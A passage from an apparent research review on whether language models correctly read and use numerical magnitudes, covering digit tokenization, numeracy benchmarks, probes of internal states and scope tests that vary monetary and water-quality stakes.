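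A tokenizer's rule for splitting digits does not always determine which tokens the model receives. *TokEval* (2026) describes tokenizers whose rule allowed groups of three digits but whose training method, an alternative to byte pair encoding, left only the ten single digits in the vocabulary. *TokSuite* (2025) notes that some models have no digit rule. To learn how a model receives a numeral, a tester should therefore look at the actual tokens where the company makes that possible.

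Models seem to learn arithmetic more easily when numbers are split into smaller tokens. In *Number Cookbook*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained models of up to three billion parameters on addition and multiplication, using tokens of one, two or three digits. Single-digit tokens generally worked best, and their advantage shrank in larger models but did not reverse.

Splitting numbers into single digits may help models more with writing numbers than with reading them. In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) trained tiny models to add three-digit numbers, and chose separately how each model read the question and how it wrote the answer. Models that wrote the answer one digit at a time learned quickly however they read the question, but models that had to write it as a single token learned less reliably.

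When Baeumel and colleagues selected the five best versions of each kind, however, the models that read digits and wrote whole numbers reached 98.9 per cent, compared with 85.3 per cent for those that read and wrote whole numbers. So the way the models read numbers seems to have mattered somewhat too.

If writing numbers is harder for models than reading them, tokenization can also interfere when a model turns a number it has read into an answer. In many models "20" is a single token, but an offer of 200,000 points takes several, and the model has to fix the first one before it generates the rest.

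### Common and rare numbers

Training text contains far more small and round numbers than others. People write "two children" or "100 guests" more often than a number like 7,318,264, and they tend to round large figures. There are also nine million seven-digit numbers, so most of them must be rare. Ni (2026) argues in *Numeracy in Large Language Models* that models therefore learn unusual numerals less well.

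The best-known evidence comes from GPT-J, an older model whose training text is public. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) counted how often each number occurred in that text, then asked GPT-J questions such as "What is 24 times 18?", always with a first number below 100. When the prompt included two solved examples, accuracy on multiplication was 77.6 percentage points higher for the most common tenth of first numbers than for the rarest tenth. For addition, the gap was 16.8 points. Multiplication accuracy differed by more than 20 points between 23 and 24 as first numbers. Even the "rare" numbers had typically appeared millions of times in the training text.

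These are correlations, and a round number like 20 is both more common than 23 and easier to multiply by. When Razeghi and colleagues asked GPT-J to convert decades into years, which only requires adding a zero, it was almost perfect after eight examples, and the gap between common and rare numbers was very small. Singh and Strouse found no strong frequency effect in GPT-3.5, but they had no access to its training text and had to estimate frequency from the order in which the tokenizer had merged digits.

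Numbers such as 100 and 1,000,000 are among the most common large numbers in training text, which probably helps scope testers who use them. A tester who replaced them with 103 and 1,038,417, to make the question look less like a textbook example, would be using numerals that appear there much less often.

### Two benchmarks of basic number skills

Tests of mathematical reasoning tend to use easy numbers, so a model can do well on them and still handle harder numbers poorly. Number Cookbook, a benchmark by Yang and colleagues, tests number skills directly. It combines 17 tasks, such as adding, finding the larger number or picking out a digit, with four formats: whole numbers, decimals, fractions and scientific notation. The models had to answer without writing out any steps.

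GPT-4o added whole numbers of up to four digits almost perfectly. Its accuracy fell to about 80 per cent for five to eight digits, 40 per cent for nine to fourteen and 15 per cent for fifteen to twenty. It was also very accurate at picking the larger of two whole numbers when they were fairly short.

With longer numbers, the models compared two numbers more accurately when they had the same length than when their lengths differed. People would find different lengths easier, because the longer whole number is always larger. Yang and colleagues suspect that the models compared digit by digit and made little use of length. That would cause errors in a scope test, where the numbers differ mainly in length, but the problem appeared only with numerals much longer than 1,000,000.

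*Exposing Numeracy Gaps* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced NumericBench, which puts numbers in long lists and in tables of share prices and weather records. On multiple-choice questions with eight options, GPT-4o was right 41.7 per cent of the time when it had to find an item in a list of numbers, and 30.6 per cent when it had to compare items. Three students got everything right.

Li and colleagues attribute these results to models treating numbers as tokens instead of magnitudes, but the questions required much more than reading a number. One task was to find the position of the smallest number between places 20 and 80 of a list, which requires careful counting. The lists averaged about 3,700 tokens and the share-price tables about 27,600, and accuracy was generally better on shorter material. NumericBench therefore provides little evidence about how models handle a scope question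 with one numeral. It is more relevant to experiments that place the stake in a long scenario with many other figures.

The first published results for both benchmarks were for models that are now old. Li and colleagues did not test any reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer.

### Ni's survey and the value of reasoning

The August 2026 survey divides number skills into representing and calculating. A model represents a number well if it gets the size and order right and recognises that 0.5, 1/2 and 50% are equal. It calculates well if it does arithmetic correctly, including on numbers longer than those it saw in training. Ni ran parts of both benchmarks on newer models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3). Every model did better at representing than at calculating, by an average of about 19 percentage points on shorter numbers and 27 on longer ones.

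The distinction between representing a number and calculating with it is roughly the right one for scope tests, since a model can represent a million jobs without being able to multiply by a million. But Ni's tests of representation also include counting digits and rounding to significant figures, so a model can score low without misjudging a magnitude.

All the models lost accuracy on longer numbers. GPT-5.4 fell from 76.6 to 40.2 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 from 82.2 to 50.0 per cent. Ni tested Gemini 3 with both a small and a large reasoning budget, which limits how much the model can reason before it answers.

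| Gemini 3 on Number Cookbook | Small budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on shorter numbers | 92.5% | 86.4% |
| Accuracy on longer numbers | 63.4% | 85.0% |
| Tokens per question, including the question | 293 | 6,247 |

The large budget almost closed the gap between short and long numbers. It also used 21 times as many tokens and made the model slightly worse on short numbers. Ni thinks the extra working introduced mistakes there. On longer numbers, calculation improved by 28.7 points and representation by only 9.3. Ni concludes that reasoning helps a model carry out a procedure but cannot correct a numeral the model has misread.

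That conclusion seems too strong. Representation scores started higher, so they had less room to rise. The comma experiment also showed that a model can rewrite a badly tokenized numeral in a better form if it has space. And the small budget may not have prevented step-by-step working. With it, Gemini 3 averaged 169 tokens in its visible answers, against 38 with the large budget, so it probably did some of its working there.

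Several of Ni's other scores look wrong. Gemini 3 with a small budget scored 26.4 per cent on GSM-Symbolic, a set of grade-school word problems adapted from GSM8K by changing the numbers, yet Ni reports that leading models score above 95 per cent on GSM8K itself. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 75.7 per cent on the standard problems and 85.5 per cent on a version with an extra clause, which ought to be harder. On lists of 100 numbers from NumericBench, GPT-5.4 scored 98.3 per cent and Claude scored 33.9 per cent. A scoring program that failed to recognise correct answers in an unexpected format could produce such gaps.

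Ni also makes smaller errors, counting 44 combinations of task and format in Number Cookbook, which has 41, and leaving a note in the bibliography to verify a source's authors. The main comparison between Gemini 3's two budgets is more believable than the model rankings because the model and the questions stayed the same, though a scoring problem could still have affected the two budgets differently.

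Ni attributes the differences between models to their tokenizers, but this is hard to reconcile with what is known about those tokenizers. Claude could compare much longer decimals than GPT-5.4 could, although the reverse-engineered Claude tokenizer groups digits the same way as GPT-4o's. Unless OpenAI changed how it groups digits for GPT-5.4, something else must explain the difference. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), a review from May, calls number tokenization a "persistent bottleneck", but the studies it cites for this date from 2023 and 2024.

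Some calculation errors come from the order in which a model writes digits, not from misreading the numbers. People add from the right so that they can carry, but a model writes its answer from the left. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) reports that models look only one digit ahead and make errors when a carry starts further to the right.

### Fractions

GPT-4o averaged below 20 per cent on Number Cookbook's fraction tasks, even with numbers of one to four digits. It multiplied fractions correctly 53 per cent of the time with two-digit numbers, 20 per cent with three digits and never with four. A much smaller Llama model that Yang and colleagues trained to write out each step scored 93 per cent with two digits and 88 per cent with three. The difficulty was mainly in calculating without writing out the steps. A scope test normally requires far less than multiplying fractions exactly, since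 the model only has to recognise that three quarters of the jobs is more than one quarter.

Models can misread decimals even in a simple comparison, and some have said that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Ni blames tokenization, because a tokenizer may turn the digits after the decimal point into the tokens "11" and "9", and 11 is the larger number. Another possible explanation is that training text contains software version numbers, and version 9.11 comes after version 9.9. Either way, a tester can avoid the problem by writing 9.90 instead of 9.9.

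### Percentages and ratios

Number Cookbook's four formats do not include percentages or ratios, and both raise problems that whole numbers do not. The amount a percentage represents depends on the total. One per cent of 40,000 jobs is 400, but one per cent of 40 million is 400,000. If a tester keeps the percentage fixed and changes the total, a model that attends only to the percentage will give a flat slope, even if it can do the multiplication when asked. The refugee-camp studies showed that people who care about shares do something similar on purpose.

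With ratios, a larger numeral can mean a smaller stake. "One copy in 100 has to do the job" describes a hundred times as many copies as "one in 10,000", if the total stays the same. A model that responds to the size of the written number will get the order backwards. Suppose that half of its answers rise in proportion to the share and the other half rise in proportion to the second number in the ratio. The slopes would be 1 and −1, averaging zero. A tester who looked only at the average would conclude that the model was indifferent to the share, while one who looked at the individual answers would notice that they fell into two clusters.

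### Number words

Writing "one million" instead of 1000000 means the model doesn't have to count zeros, because common words such as "million" and "billion" are usually single tokens. The model must instead have learned the value of each word from text written by people, and it could pick up the error that Landy, Silbert and Goldin found in many adults, who misplace one million on a number line. Any model that can convert "one billion" into digits has the correct value available, but it is unclear whether the model uses that value when nobody has asked for the conversion.

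People also use number words loosely. Someone who says they have heard a song a million times means they have heard it very often, but people rarely write 1,000,000 in that sense. A model could reasonably read both "a million alphabetising jobs" and "a billion alphabetising jobs" as "a huge number of jobs". Its answers would then be flat because it treated the numbers as exaggerations. Putting the digits next to the words would make that reading less likely.

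### When misreading could still flatten a slope

Success in mathematics is good evidence that a model can report a magnitude, but weaker evidence that it uses the magnitude in a quick answer about its preferences. AI systems proved major theorems in 2026. In October, for example, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about how sharply waves can focus that had been open since 1991. A system capable of this can presumably tell a hundred from a million. But such proofs contain few long numerals, and models typically reach them through long reasoning that they or a proof checker can correct, whereas in a scope test the model often has to give one number immediately.

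A misreading must also be very large to produce a failure. Suppose a model values every job equally and reads 100 correctly, but loses some of the zeros in 1,000,000.

| Size that the model takes "1,000,000" to stand for | Scope slope |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 0.75 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 |
| about 250 | 0.1 |

The slope would fall below 0.1 only if the model took a million for about 250 or less. Errors like those of GPT-3.5, which kept the first three digits and the length, would make no visible difference. Small errors matter more when the stakes are closer together. A model that reads 10,000 as 1,000 will treat stakes of 1,000 and 10,000 as equal. A lost zero can also push a borderline slope below 0.1. If a model's values alone would give a slope of 0.12 between 100 and 1,000,000, reading 1,000,000 as 100,000 lowers it to 0.09.

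Misreading is therefore an unlikely cause of a flat slope in a recent leading model when the prompts use whole numbers of up to about nine digits, written with commas. It is a more plausible cause when they use long strings of digits without commas, ratios whose second number changes, or stakes that the model has to work out from several other figures. Mixed notation is another risk, at least in small open models like those that Yuchi, Du and Eisner tested. Misreading is also more plausible in small models generally, since tokenization has tended to cause fewer problems as models grew.

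The answer format matters as much as the numeral. A model that must reply with a single number has no room to copy out the stake, count its zeros or multiply it. Ni's results suggest that letting a model reason before answering would help most with long numerals and least with short ones, where it may even do slight harm. The tester could also check the reasoning for misreadings that the final answer would hide, such as "10,000 jobs" when the question said 1,000,000.

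## What a model's internal states contain about magnitude

When a model answers with a single number, testers have no written reasoning to check for misreadings. Researchers who can download the model can instead use a probe to read a number's size from the model's internal states.

### Training a probe

Yuchi and colleagues wrote 11,200 of their mixed-notation questions, each asking which of two numbers is larger. They gave the questions to seven models and saved the internal state at the last token of each numeral. In Mistral-7B, that state is a list of 4,096 numbers in every layer. The probe multiplies each entry in the list by a weight and adds up the results:

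estimated logarithm of the size = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*₄₀₉₆*h*₄₀₉₆ + *b*

Here *h*₁ to *h*₄₀₉₆ are the entries of the state, and the weights *w* and the constant *b* are the same for every numeral. Using 8,000 of the questions, the researchers chose the weights that brought the estimates closest to the true logarithms, with a penalty for large weights. They used another 1,600 to pick the best layer and the last 1,600 to test the result.

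A yes-or-no probe uses the model's internal state at the end of the question to estimate the probability that the first of the two numbers is larger.

Testing on fresh questions matters because a probe with thousands of weights can fit almost anything. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, fitted a probe with 4,096 weights to only 26 numbers, and the fit was perfect at every layer. Cacioli acknowledges that the perfect fit reflects the number of weights, not how well the model represents numbers.

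Even a probe that does well on fresh questions may work only under narrow conditions. Yuchi and colleagues trained a probe on Mistral-7B's states for ordinary decimals and tested it on scientific notation, where it accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in the logarithms. A probe trained on scientific notation and tested on decimals accounted for 34 per cent, and one trained on both notations accounted for more than 99 per cent. The median error was 19 per cent on numerals from real scientific papers, compared with 2.3 per cent on the artificial questions. A 19 per cent error in one stake would change the scope slope between 100 and 1,000,000 by only about 0.02, but half of the numerals had larger errors.

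### When the probe beats the model's own answer

The yes-or-no probe was right at least 93 per cent of the time in all seven models. The models' own answers, given after one solved example in the prompt, were much less accurate. Yuchi and colleagues then trained the models further (fine-tuning) on the same kind of question.

| Model | Probe | Own answer, one example | Own answer, fine-tuned | Own answer, fine-tuned with probe |
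|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 95.6% | 57.8% | 86.7% | 89.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 97.4% | 64.2% | 84.1% | 95.2% |
| Llama-2-7B | 98.4% | 50.8% | 94.4% | 94.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 94.8% | 55.1% | 96.4% | 95.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 96.4% | 50.0% | 95.7% | 99.3% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 93.5% | 53.4% | 87.8% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.9% | 70.0% | 96.2% | 99.0% |

The comparison between the first two columns favours the probe, which learned from 8,000 labelled questions while the model was given only one. Some of the models were hardly comparing the numbers. Llama-2, for example, always picked the number in the same position as the right answer in the example it was given, and swapping the example's two numbers reversed its choices. All the models improved with up to five examples, but models of this size stayed near chance when the two numbers were within about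 7 per cent of each other.

Ordinary fine-tuning raised the average from 57 to 92 per cent. So the information was nearly usable, and most of the models needed only practice at the task to answer well. For the last column, the researchers also rewarded each model during fine-tuning for states from which the probe could read the right answer. This raised the average to 95 per cent, although Llama-3.1 did slightly worse. Yuchi and colleagues conclude that better internal knowledge leads to better answers. Their experiment supports this only indirectly, because the extra training could have changed much else in the models, and the researchers did not alter any state while a model was answering.

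OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered 94 per cent of the mixed-notation questions correctly, and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini 92 per cent. Their errors were most common with close numbers but occurred at every ratio, so a tester who mixes notations runs a small risk of error even when the stakes are far apart. Nobody outside OpenAI can probe these models' internal states. Yuchi and colleagues also list the single question format and the lack of negative exponents as limits of their study.

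The reported 100 per cent accuracy for numbers in the same notation does not hold for every prompt. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, gave Llama 3 8B pairs of numbers below 1,000 that differed in one digit, and it picked the larger 92 to 97 per cent of the time. Cacioli gave Mistral-7B-Instruct pairs labelled A and B, and it scored exactly 50 per cent because it favoured one position. The question's format is a more likely cause than Cacioli's explanation, which is that training left Mistral unable to use its number code for comparisons. In another part of the same study, Mistral and the other main model both scored above 97 per cent on comparisons of digits.

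Similar gaps appear on subjects other than numbers. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared six base models, which are trained only to predict text, with versions further trained as assistants. Probes could tell true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, including negated statements, but several base models answered questions about the negated statements poorly. Assistant training fixed those answers, but it made answers worse on average when the models were asked whether a person or an AI had written a German text.

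Laubrock also told the models how common AI-written texts were. The base models adjusted their answers less than the stated rate warranted, and most of the assistants adjusted more than it warranted. Later training therefore affects how strongly a number in the prompt moves a model's answer, so a tester should not assume that a base model's results apply to the assistant built on it.

### Logarithms, digits and strings

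A probe can recover sizes, but researchers disagree about how models store them. AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues argued in *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) that models store sizes on a compressed, roughly logarithmic scale. They gave six models numbers close to powers of ten and looked for the direction along which the internal states varied most. A direction here is a fixed set of weights, as in a probe, but this method finds it without using the numbers' true values.

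They then measured the gaps between successive powers of ten along that direction. The ratio of each gap to the one before it would be 1 on a logarithmic scale and 10 on a proportional scale. For the six models it ranged from 0.54 to 1.33, much closer to logarithmic. But when AlQuabeh and colleagues used a method that, unlike the first, fits the direction to the true values, the ratio ranged from 1.15 to about 15. The states evidently contain several directions related to size, with different spacing. The main one accounted for only 31 to 60 per cent of the variation, and in Llama-3.1-8B it did not order the numbers well.

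Levy and Geva proposed that models store each digit of a number separately, with the digit's ten possible values arranged in a circle like the hours on a clock face, so that 9 is next to 0. They trained a probe to read each digit in numbers up to 2,000. On numbers left out of the training, it got every digit right 91 per cent of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92 per cent in Mistral 7B. A probe that treated the whole number as one position on a single large circle succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time. A probe may therefore fail only because the researcher looked for the wrong kind of code.

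The errors in Llama's answers fit this account. When it added seven numbers, most of its wrong totals were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. When it compared two numbers, it got 8 per cent of the pairs wrong when they differed in the hundreds digit and 6 per cent when they differed in the units. A system that represented only a noisy estimate of overall size would make far fewer mistakes on the hundreds than on the units.

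Levy and Geva tested whether the model used the digit code by rotating one digit halfway round its circle in an early layer, which should change 375 to 325, for example. They then had the model complete "375 + 0 =". The model gave exactly the intended number 10 to 15 per cent of the time and came near it about half the time, whereas a random replacement would match it 0.1 per cent of the time. The digit code therefore affects the output, but Levy and Geva allow that the model may also contain other codes.

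Later studies found circular or wave-like codes in many more models. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that numbers can be decoded almost perfectly from their tokens' states before the first layer, except in OLMo 2 32B. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) extends the result to six models reading numbers in ordinary language.

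*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) showed that such patterns are easy to over-interpret. It found waves that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers in every system it examined, and even in plain counts of how often each number occurs in text. In an LSTM, an older kind of neural network, the waves were strong, but a probe could not read a number's remainder from them. A probe could do so in several kinds of modern language model, with near-perfect results in models from 124 million to 671 billion parameters. This is the best evidence of number codes in very large models, but it covers only remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. Those remainders depend only on a number's last digit, so they are the same for 100 and 1,000,000.

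Models also treat numerals partly as strings of characters. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to rate how similar each pair of whole numbers below 1,000 was. Differences in the numbers' logarithms explained 61 per cent of the variation in the ratings. Adding the number of single-character edits needed to turn one numeral into the other raised this to 73 per cent. By the edit measure, 1,000 is as close to 10,000 as to 2,000, because each is one edit away.

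People might also call 100 and 200 similar because the numerals look alike, so the ratings could reflect a vague question. That explanation is less likely for Marjieh and colleagues' follow-up. They told the models that a task required a concentration of, say, 785 parts per million, and asked whether a test tube with 685 or one with 791 was closer. The table shows how often three of the models chose the tube whose numeral looked similar but whose concentration was further off.

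| Model | Wrong choices, three-digit numbers | Wrong choices, five-digit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.9% | 47.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11.4% | 19.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.02% | 0.41% |

In a March 2026 study, Cacioli set out to reconcile these findings by measuring the distances between a model's states for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, mainly in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. In Llama's best layers, differences in logarithms accounted for 83 to 88 per cent of the variation in distance, while plain differences accounted for 14 to 32 per cent. An earlier group had concluded from linear probes that models encode numbers linearly. Cacioli argues that a logarithmic curve is nearly straight over a short range, so a linear probe can succeed even when the encoding is logarithmic.

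Cacioli's study does not rule out the digit code. It compared the effect of a number's size with the effect of how many digits it has, and found size much more important. But Levy and Geva's claim is about the value of each digit. All but one of Cacioli's test numbers from 10 upwards ended in zero, so the units digit hardly varied and a separate code for it would have been hard to detect. The simplest reading of the evidence is that models hold both a logarithmic code and a digit code.

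The number of digits has its own effect on a model's internal states, separate from magnitude. Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, found that the states of six small models separate numbers on either side of 10, and of 100, by more than the difference in their logarithms predicts. Some of these models could not correctly classify numbers as having one digit or more than one, even though their states distinguished the two. The extra separation is useful for scope tests because stakes such as 100 and 10,000 differ in number of digits.

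### Quantities with units

A stake often comes with a unit, such as hours of work or tonnes of food, so a model has to combine the numeral with the unit to get the size. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked models with 4 to 32 billion parameters questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" The models did well when one quantity was much larger than the other, but their accuracy fell sharply as the two got closer.

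A careful respondent would convert both lengths to the same unit and compare them. Sasaki and colleagues suspected that the models instead relied separately on which numeral is larger and which unit is larger. These two cues agree for 5 m and 2 cm but conflict for 110 cm and 1.2 m.

To test this, the researchers measured how strongly a model preferred one answer to the other and tried to predict that preference with simple formulas. Across all the metric lengths they gave Qwen3-4B, the true difference in size accounted for 69 per cent of the variation in preference, and the two crude cues for 82 per cent. The errors on close pairs were far from random, because among pairs within a factor of about 1.6 of each other, the cues accounted for 76 per cent of the variation and the true difference for 2 per cent.

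Sasaki and colleagues then trained a method to find the parts of a model's internal state that carry the numeral cue and the unit cue. They replaced both parts with those from other questions, for instance the numeral cue from one and the unit cue from another, and checked whether the model's answer changed to the one the new combination implied. At every layer they reported, this steered the answers more reliably than replacing the two lengths as they would appear on a common scale. Replacing the common-scale lengths still worked better than chance, so the models may also do some conversion. The ranking was the same in models of up to 32 billion parameters.

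The researchers caution that their formulas are a simplified description of the models' behaviour and that other mechanisms could produce it. They also studied only models that answer without reasoning first. A version of Qwen3-4B that does reason first often wrote out the unit conversion correctly.

If the tester keeps one unit, stakes that differ by a factor of 10,000 are far outside the range where these models struggled. Changing the unit between conversations is riskier, because a model that responded mainly to the numeral might offer more points to avoid 48 hours of alphabetising than to avoid two days of it. Sasaki and colleagues tested only lengths and masses, but Cacioli found that Llama and Mistral compared durations in mixed units no better than chance. Cacioli had planned to repeat the test with a single unit if the models' states for equal amounts in different units were dissimilar.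 They were, but Cacioli did not run the second test, so the models may have failed at converting the units or at comparing durations at all.

### Changing a magnitude inside a model

Cacioli also tried to change the size a model was acting on. In layer 5 of Llama-3-8B, pushing the states along the direction for size shifted the probability of an answer by an average of 2.8 percentage points, about four times as much as pushing them in random directions. In layer 23, where the logarithmic spacing was clearest, the push had little more effect than a random one. Cacioli concludes that the layer with the clearest number code is not necessarily the one the model uses. But the direction came from the probe that had fitted 26 numbers perfectly, so a better direction might have had more effect.

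*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, September 2026) offers a possible reason for the weak effect in late layers. The study traced how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers, finds the larger of two two-digit numbers. The researchers copied parts of the model's internal state from one prompt into another and checked whether the answer changed.

1. By layer 13, the model has stored the size of each number along a single direction at that number's place in the text.
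2. In layer 14, a component called an attention head copies the size of the first number to the place of the second, where the model adds the two codes together.
3. Individual units in layer 14 compare the numbers within limited ranges, for example when both are small.
4. Units in layer 15 combine these partial comparisons into a single signal for which number is larger.

The model therefore finishes the comparison about halfway through its layers. If Llama works similarly, a change to the numbers' states in layer 23 would come too late to affect the comparison.

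Hindupur and colleagues found that a model's states for different numbers lie along a curve, as other researchers had found, but that moving a state along one straight direction was enough to change the model's answer. The shape researchers see in the states can therefore be quite different from the part the model uses. The study covered one model and mostly one short prompt, so models may use the curve in other tasks.

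In one experiment, researchers asked a model whether 3 or 10 was larger, and replaced its internal state for the 3 with the state from a prompt containing 60. The model answered "3". It had used the inserted size to choose the first number, then copied the numeral from the original prompt. So in a scope test, a model that correctly repeats "1,000,000" in its answer may still be acting on a different size.

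### The evidence by size of model

| Grade | Evidence | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded | Probes read a number's size or digits from the internal states | About 1 to 32 billion |
| Encoded | Probes read remainders that depend only on the last digit | Up to 671 billion |
| Reportable | Nearly perfect comparisons in the same notation, if the format suits the model | 7 to 8 billion |
| Reportable | 50 to 70 per cent correct in mixed notation after one example | 7 to 8 billion |
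| Reportable | 92 to 94 per cent correct in mixed notation (GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini) | Undisclosed |
| Used | Changing the internal state changes which number or quantity the model calls larger | 4 to 32 billion |

There is less evidence about the models that a welfare researcher would most want to test. Outsiders can't record the internal states of closed models, so they have only the models' answers. These suggest that larger models report magnitudes more reliably, since GPT-4o almost never chose the wrong test tube and GPT-4.1 did far better in mixed notation than any of the small models. Both models are well behind the leading models of late 2026.

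In nearly all the interventions, the model had to compare two numbers, which requires using their sizes. But a model can answer a question about preferences without using the sizes of the numbers in it, and none of these experiments changed a model's internal representation of a magnitude and measured the effect on how much the model valued something.

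## Experiments that vary monetary, human and environmental stakes

Several research groups have varied sums of money, numbers of lives and areas of polluted water to see whether models' answers change. Such tests date back to at least 2023, when GPT-3.5 was asked in an informal test how much of its revenue a company should spend on a problem that affected a given percentage of its staff. The model gave the same answer for every percentage above 25, but its answers changed with the percentage when all the questions were in one chat.

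### Wins and losses of up to £12

Marks and Vollberg found the same contrast in models' ratings of small wins and losses. The models read that each outcome depended on picking the right one of two shapes, with an even chance of success, and then rated the outcome from −50 to +50. The study used 20 sums from £0.20 to £12, each as a win and as a loss, and ran every model 30 times.

The fitted exponents are scope slopes. When each prompt contained one sum of money, none of the nine chat models had an exponent above 0.37. A standard estimate for people, based on their choices between gambles, is 0.88. OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 also answered in two other formats, and repeated all the tests with percentage changes in a share price.

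| What the prompt contained | Scope slope, pounds | Scope slope, share price |
|---|---|---|
| One amount | 0.16 to 0.20 | 0.26 to 0.43 |
| One amount, plus the model's earlier ratings | 0.34 to 0.56 | 0.52 to 0.68 |
| All the amounts | 0.87 to 0.98 | 0.98 to 0.99 |

Misread numerals are very unlikely to explain the flat ratings in the first row, because the amounts are short and common in training text. If these two models valued money in proportion to the amount and read £0.20 correctly, they would have to misread £12 as about £0.40 to £0.45 to produce slopes that low.

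In separate prompts, Marks and Vollberg also offered each model a choice between a gamble and a certain sum, using the same range of amounts. Five of the nine models took the gamble at least 94 per cent of the time when its average payout was higher than the certain sum, and at most 10 per cent of the time when it was lower, so they had clearly read and used the amounts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.1 70B followed the averages less closely. The evidence is weaker for the other two models, since GPT-4o mini took more than half of the gambles with a lower average payout and Llama 4 Maverick seldom gambled at all.

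### Why the single ratings were flat

The upper limit of the rating scale explains some of the flatness. GPT-4o mini's fitted rating for winning £1 was about 48 out of 50, which left almost no room to rate £12 higher. Gemini 3 Flash's ratings for its larger wins reached the top of the scale, and its slope for wins was only 0.15. Its slope for losses was 0.35, and its ratings for large losses averaged about half the maximum.

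But Claude Sonnet 4.5's fitted ratings for wins rise from about 24 at £0.20 to 27 at £12, leaving nearly half of the positive scale unused. Something other than the top of the scale must have kept those ratings nearly level.

A likely cause is that the model has nothing to compare the amount with, as when people judged the music dictionaries one at a time. A prompt that mentions only £12 doesn't indicate whether the next will mention £1 or £10,000, so the model has no basis for how much of the scale to leave for other amounts. Marks and Vollberg suggest that it then relies on how people usually write about winning money. Their results for Llama 3.1 405B, a base model with no training as an assistant, fit this suggestion. Its exponent was about 0.07, although it answered slightly different prompts in an earlier round.

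The format with earlier ratings is the best evidence that comparison matters. When all the amounts are in one prompt, the model replies with a numbered list, which may itself encourage it to spread out its ratings. When the model is shown its earlier ratings, it still answers one question at a time, yet the slopes for pounds were two to three times as steep as with one amount alone. Individual runs varied a great deal, from nearly straight lines to curves that jumped to a high rating and stayed there.

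The steep slopes in the last row are hard to interpret because a model can produce a slope near 1 in two ways, whatever it values. A model that sees the whole list can give the largest amount the top rating and space the others evenly below it, at about 4.2 points per pound. Kimi K2.5 seems to have done this, since its fitted ratings reach about 50 for a £12 win or loss. A model can also copy the amounts and rate £5 as 5. GPT-5 nano's fitted curve gives 1.6 points for £1 and about 18 for £12, which is closer to copying than to filling the scale. A check for ratings that repeated the stated amount flagged more than a handful only in this condition, and removing them did not change the study's main conclusions.

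The single ratings therefore understate the models' ability to respond to amounts, and the joint ratings may overstate how much the amounts matter to them. If the choices reflect the models' preferences better than the ratings do, the flat ratings of the five models that chose consistently are false negatives. But the choices may not be the better guide, because a model can pick the gamble with the higher average by doing the arithmetic that textbooks recommend. Marks and Vollberg also found no reliable sign that a model's own ratings predicted its choices better than the sums of money did.

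### Paying for cleaner water

Alexander and Kling took their questions from a published survey of households in the Upper Mississippi, Ohio and Tennessee river basins. The survey graded water from Level 1, its natural state, to Level 6, extreme degradation. Households voted on policies that would improve the water in return for a yearly tax lasting five years.

Alexander and Kling gave this text to six models and told each one that it was advising a family of four. A failure in that role is a mistake rather than an unusual preference, but the results describe the models' advice, not what the models themselves care about.

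The experiment combined three improvements with three regions, ten taxes from $20 to $3,000 and three household incomes. Each model voted ten times on every combination, for a total of 16,200 votes. Alexander and Kling defined a policy's value as the lowest tax at which fewer than half the votes were yes.

In the nested test, one policy brings all water up to at least Level 2, and another brings it up only to Level 3. The first policy provides all the improvements of the second and more. The test uses no large numbers, but a model that favoured the bigger level number would choose the worse policy. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 valued the worse policy more highly, in one comparison at the lowest income, and the difference was small enough to be chance. However, the test was easy to pass. A model that votes yes at every price gives no usable value for either policy, and Alexander and Kling did not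 score a comparison when both policies still had at least half the votes at $3,000.

The test of area was harder. The full study region contains the family's local watershed and is about 25 times larger, so cleaning up the region should be worth at least as much. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o priced the region below the local watershed in five of eight comparisons, though only one of the five differences was statistically significant. For a family earning $35,000, Claude Sonnet 4.5 valued bringing water up to Level 3 at $919 a year for the region and $1,620 a year for the local watershed. The two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, passed every comparison that could be scored.

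Passing requires only that the value does not fall. A second set of estimates shows that the scope slopes of the newest models are still very low. These estimates come from curves fitted to the votes for a family earning $75,000, while the figures for people are averages from the original survey.

| Respondent | Improvement | Local watershed | Region | Scope slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | One level everywhere | $1,155 | $1,463 | 0.07 |
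| Claude Sonnet 5 | At least Level 3 | $1,220 | $1,058 | −0.04 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | One level everywhere | $1,623 | $2,066 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | At least Level 3 | $1,184 | $1,747 | 0.12 |
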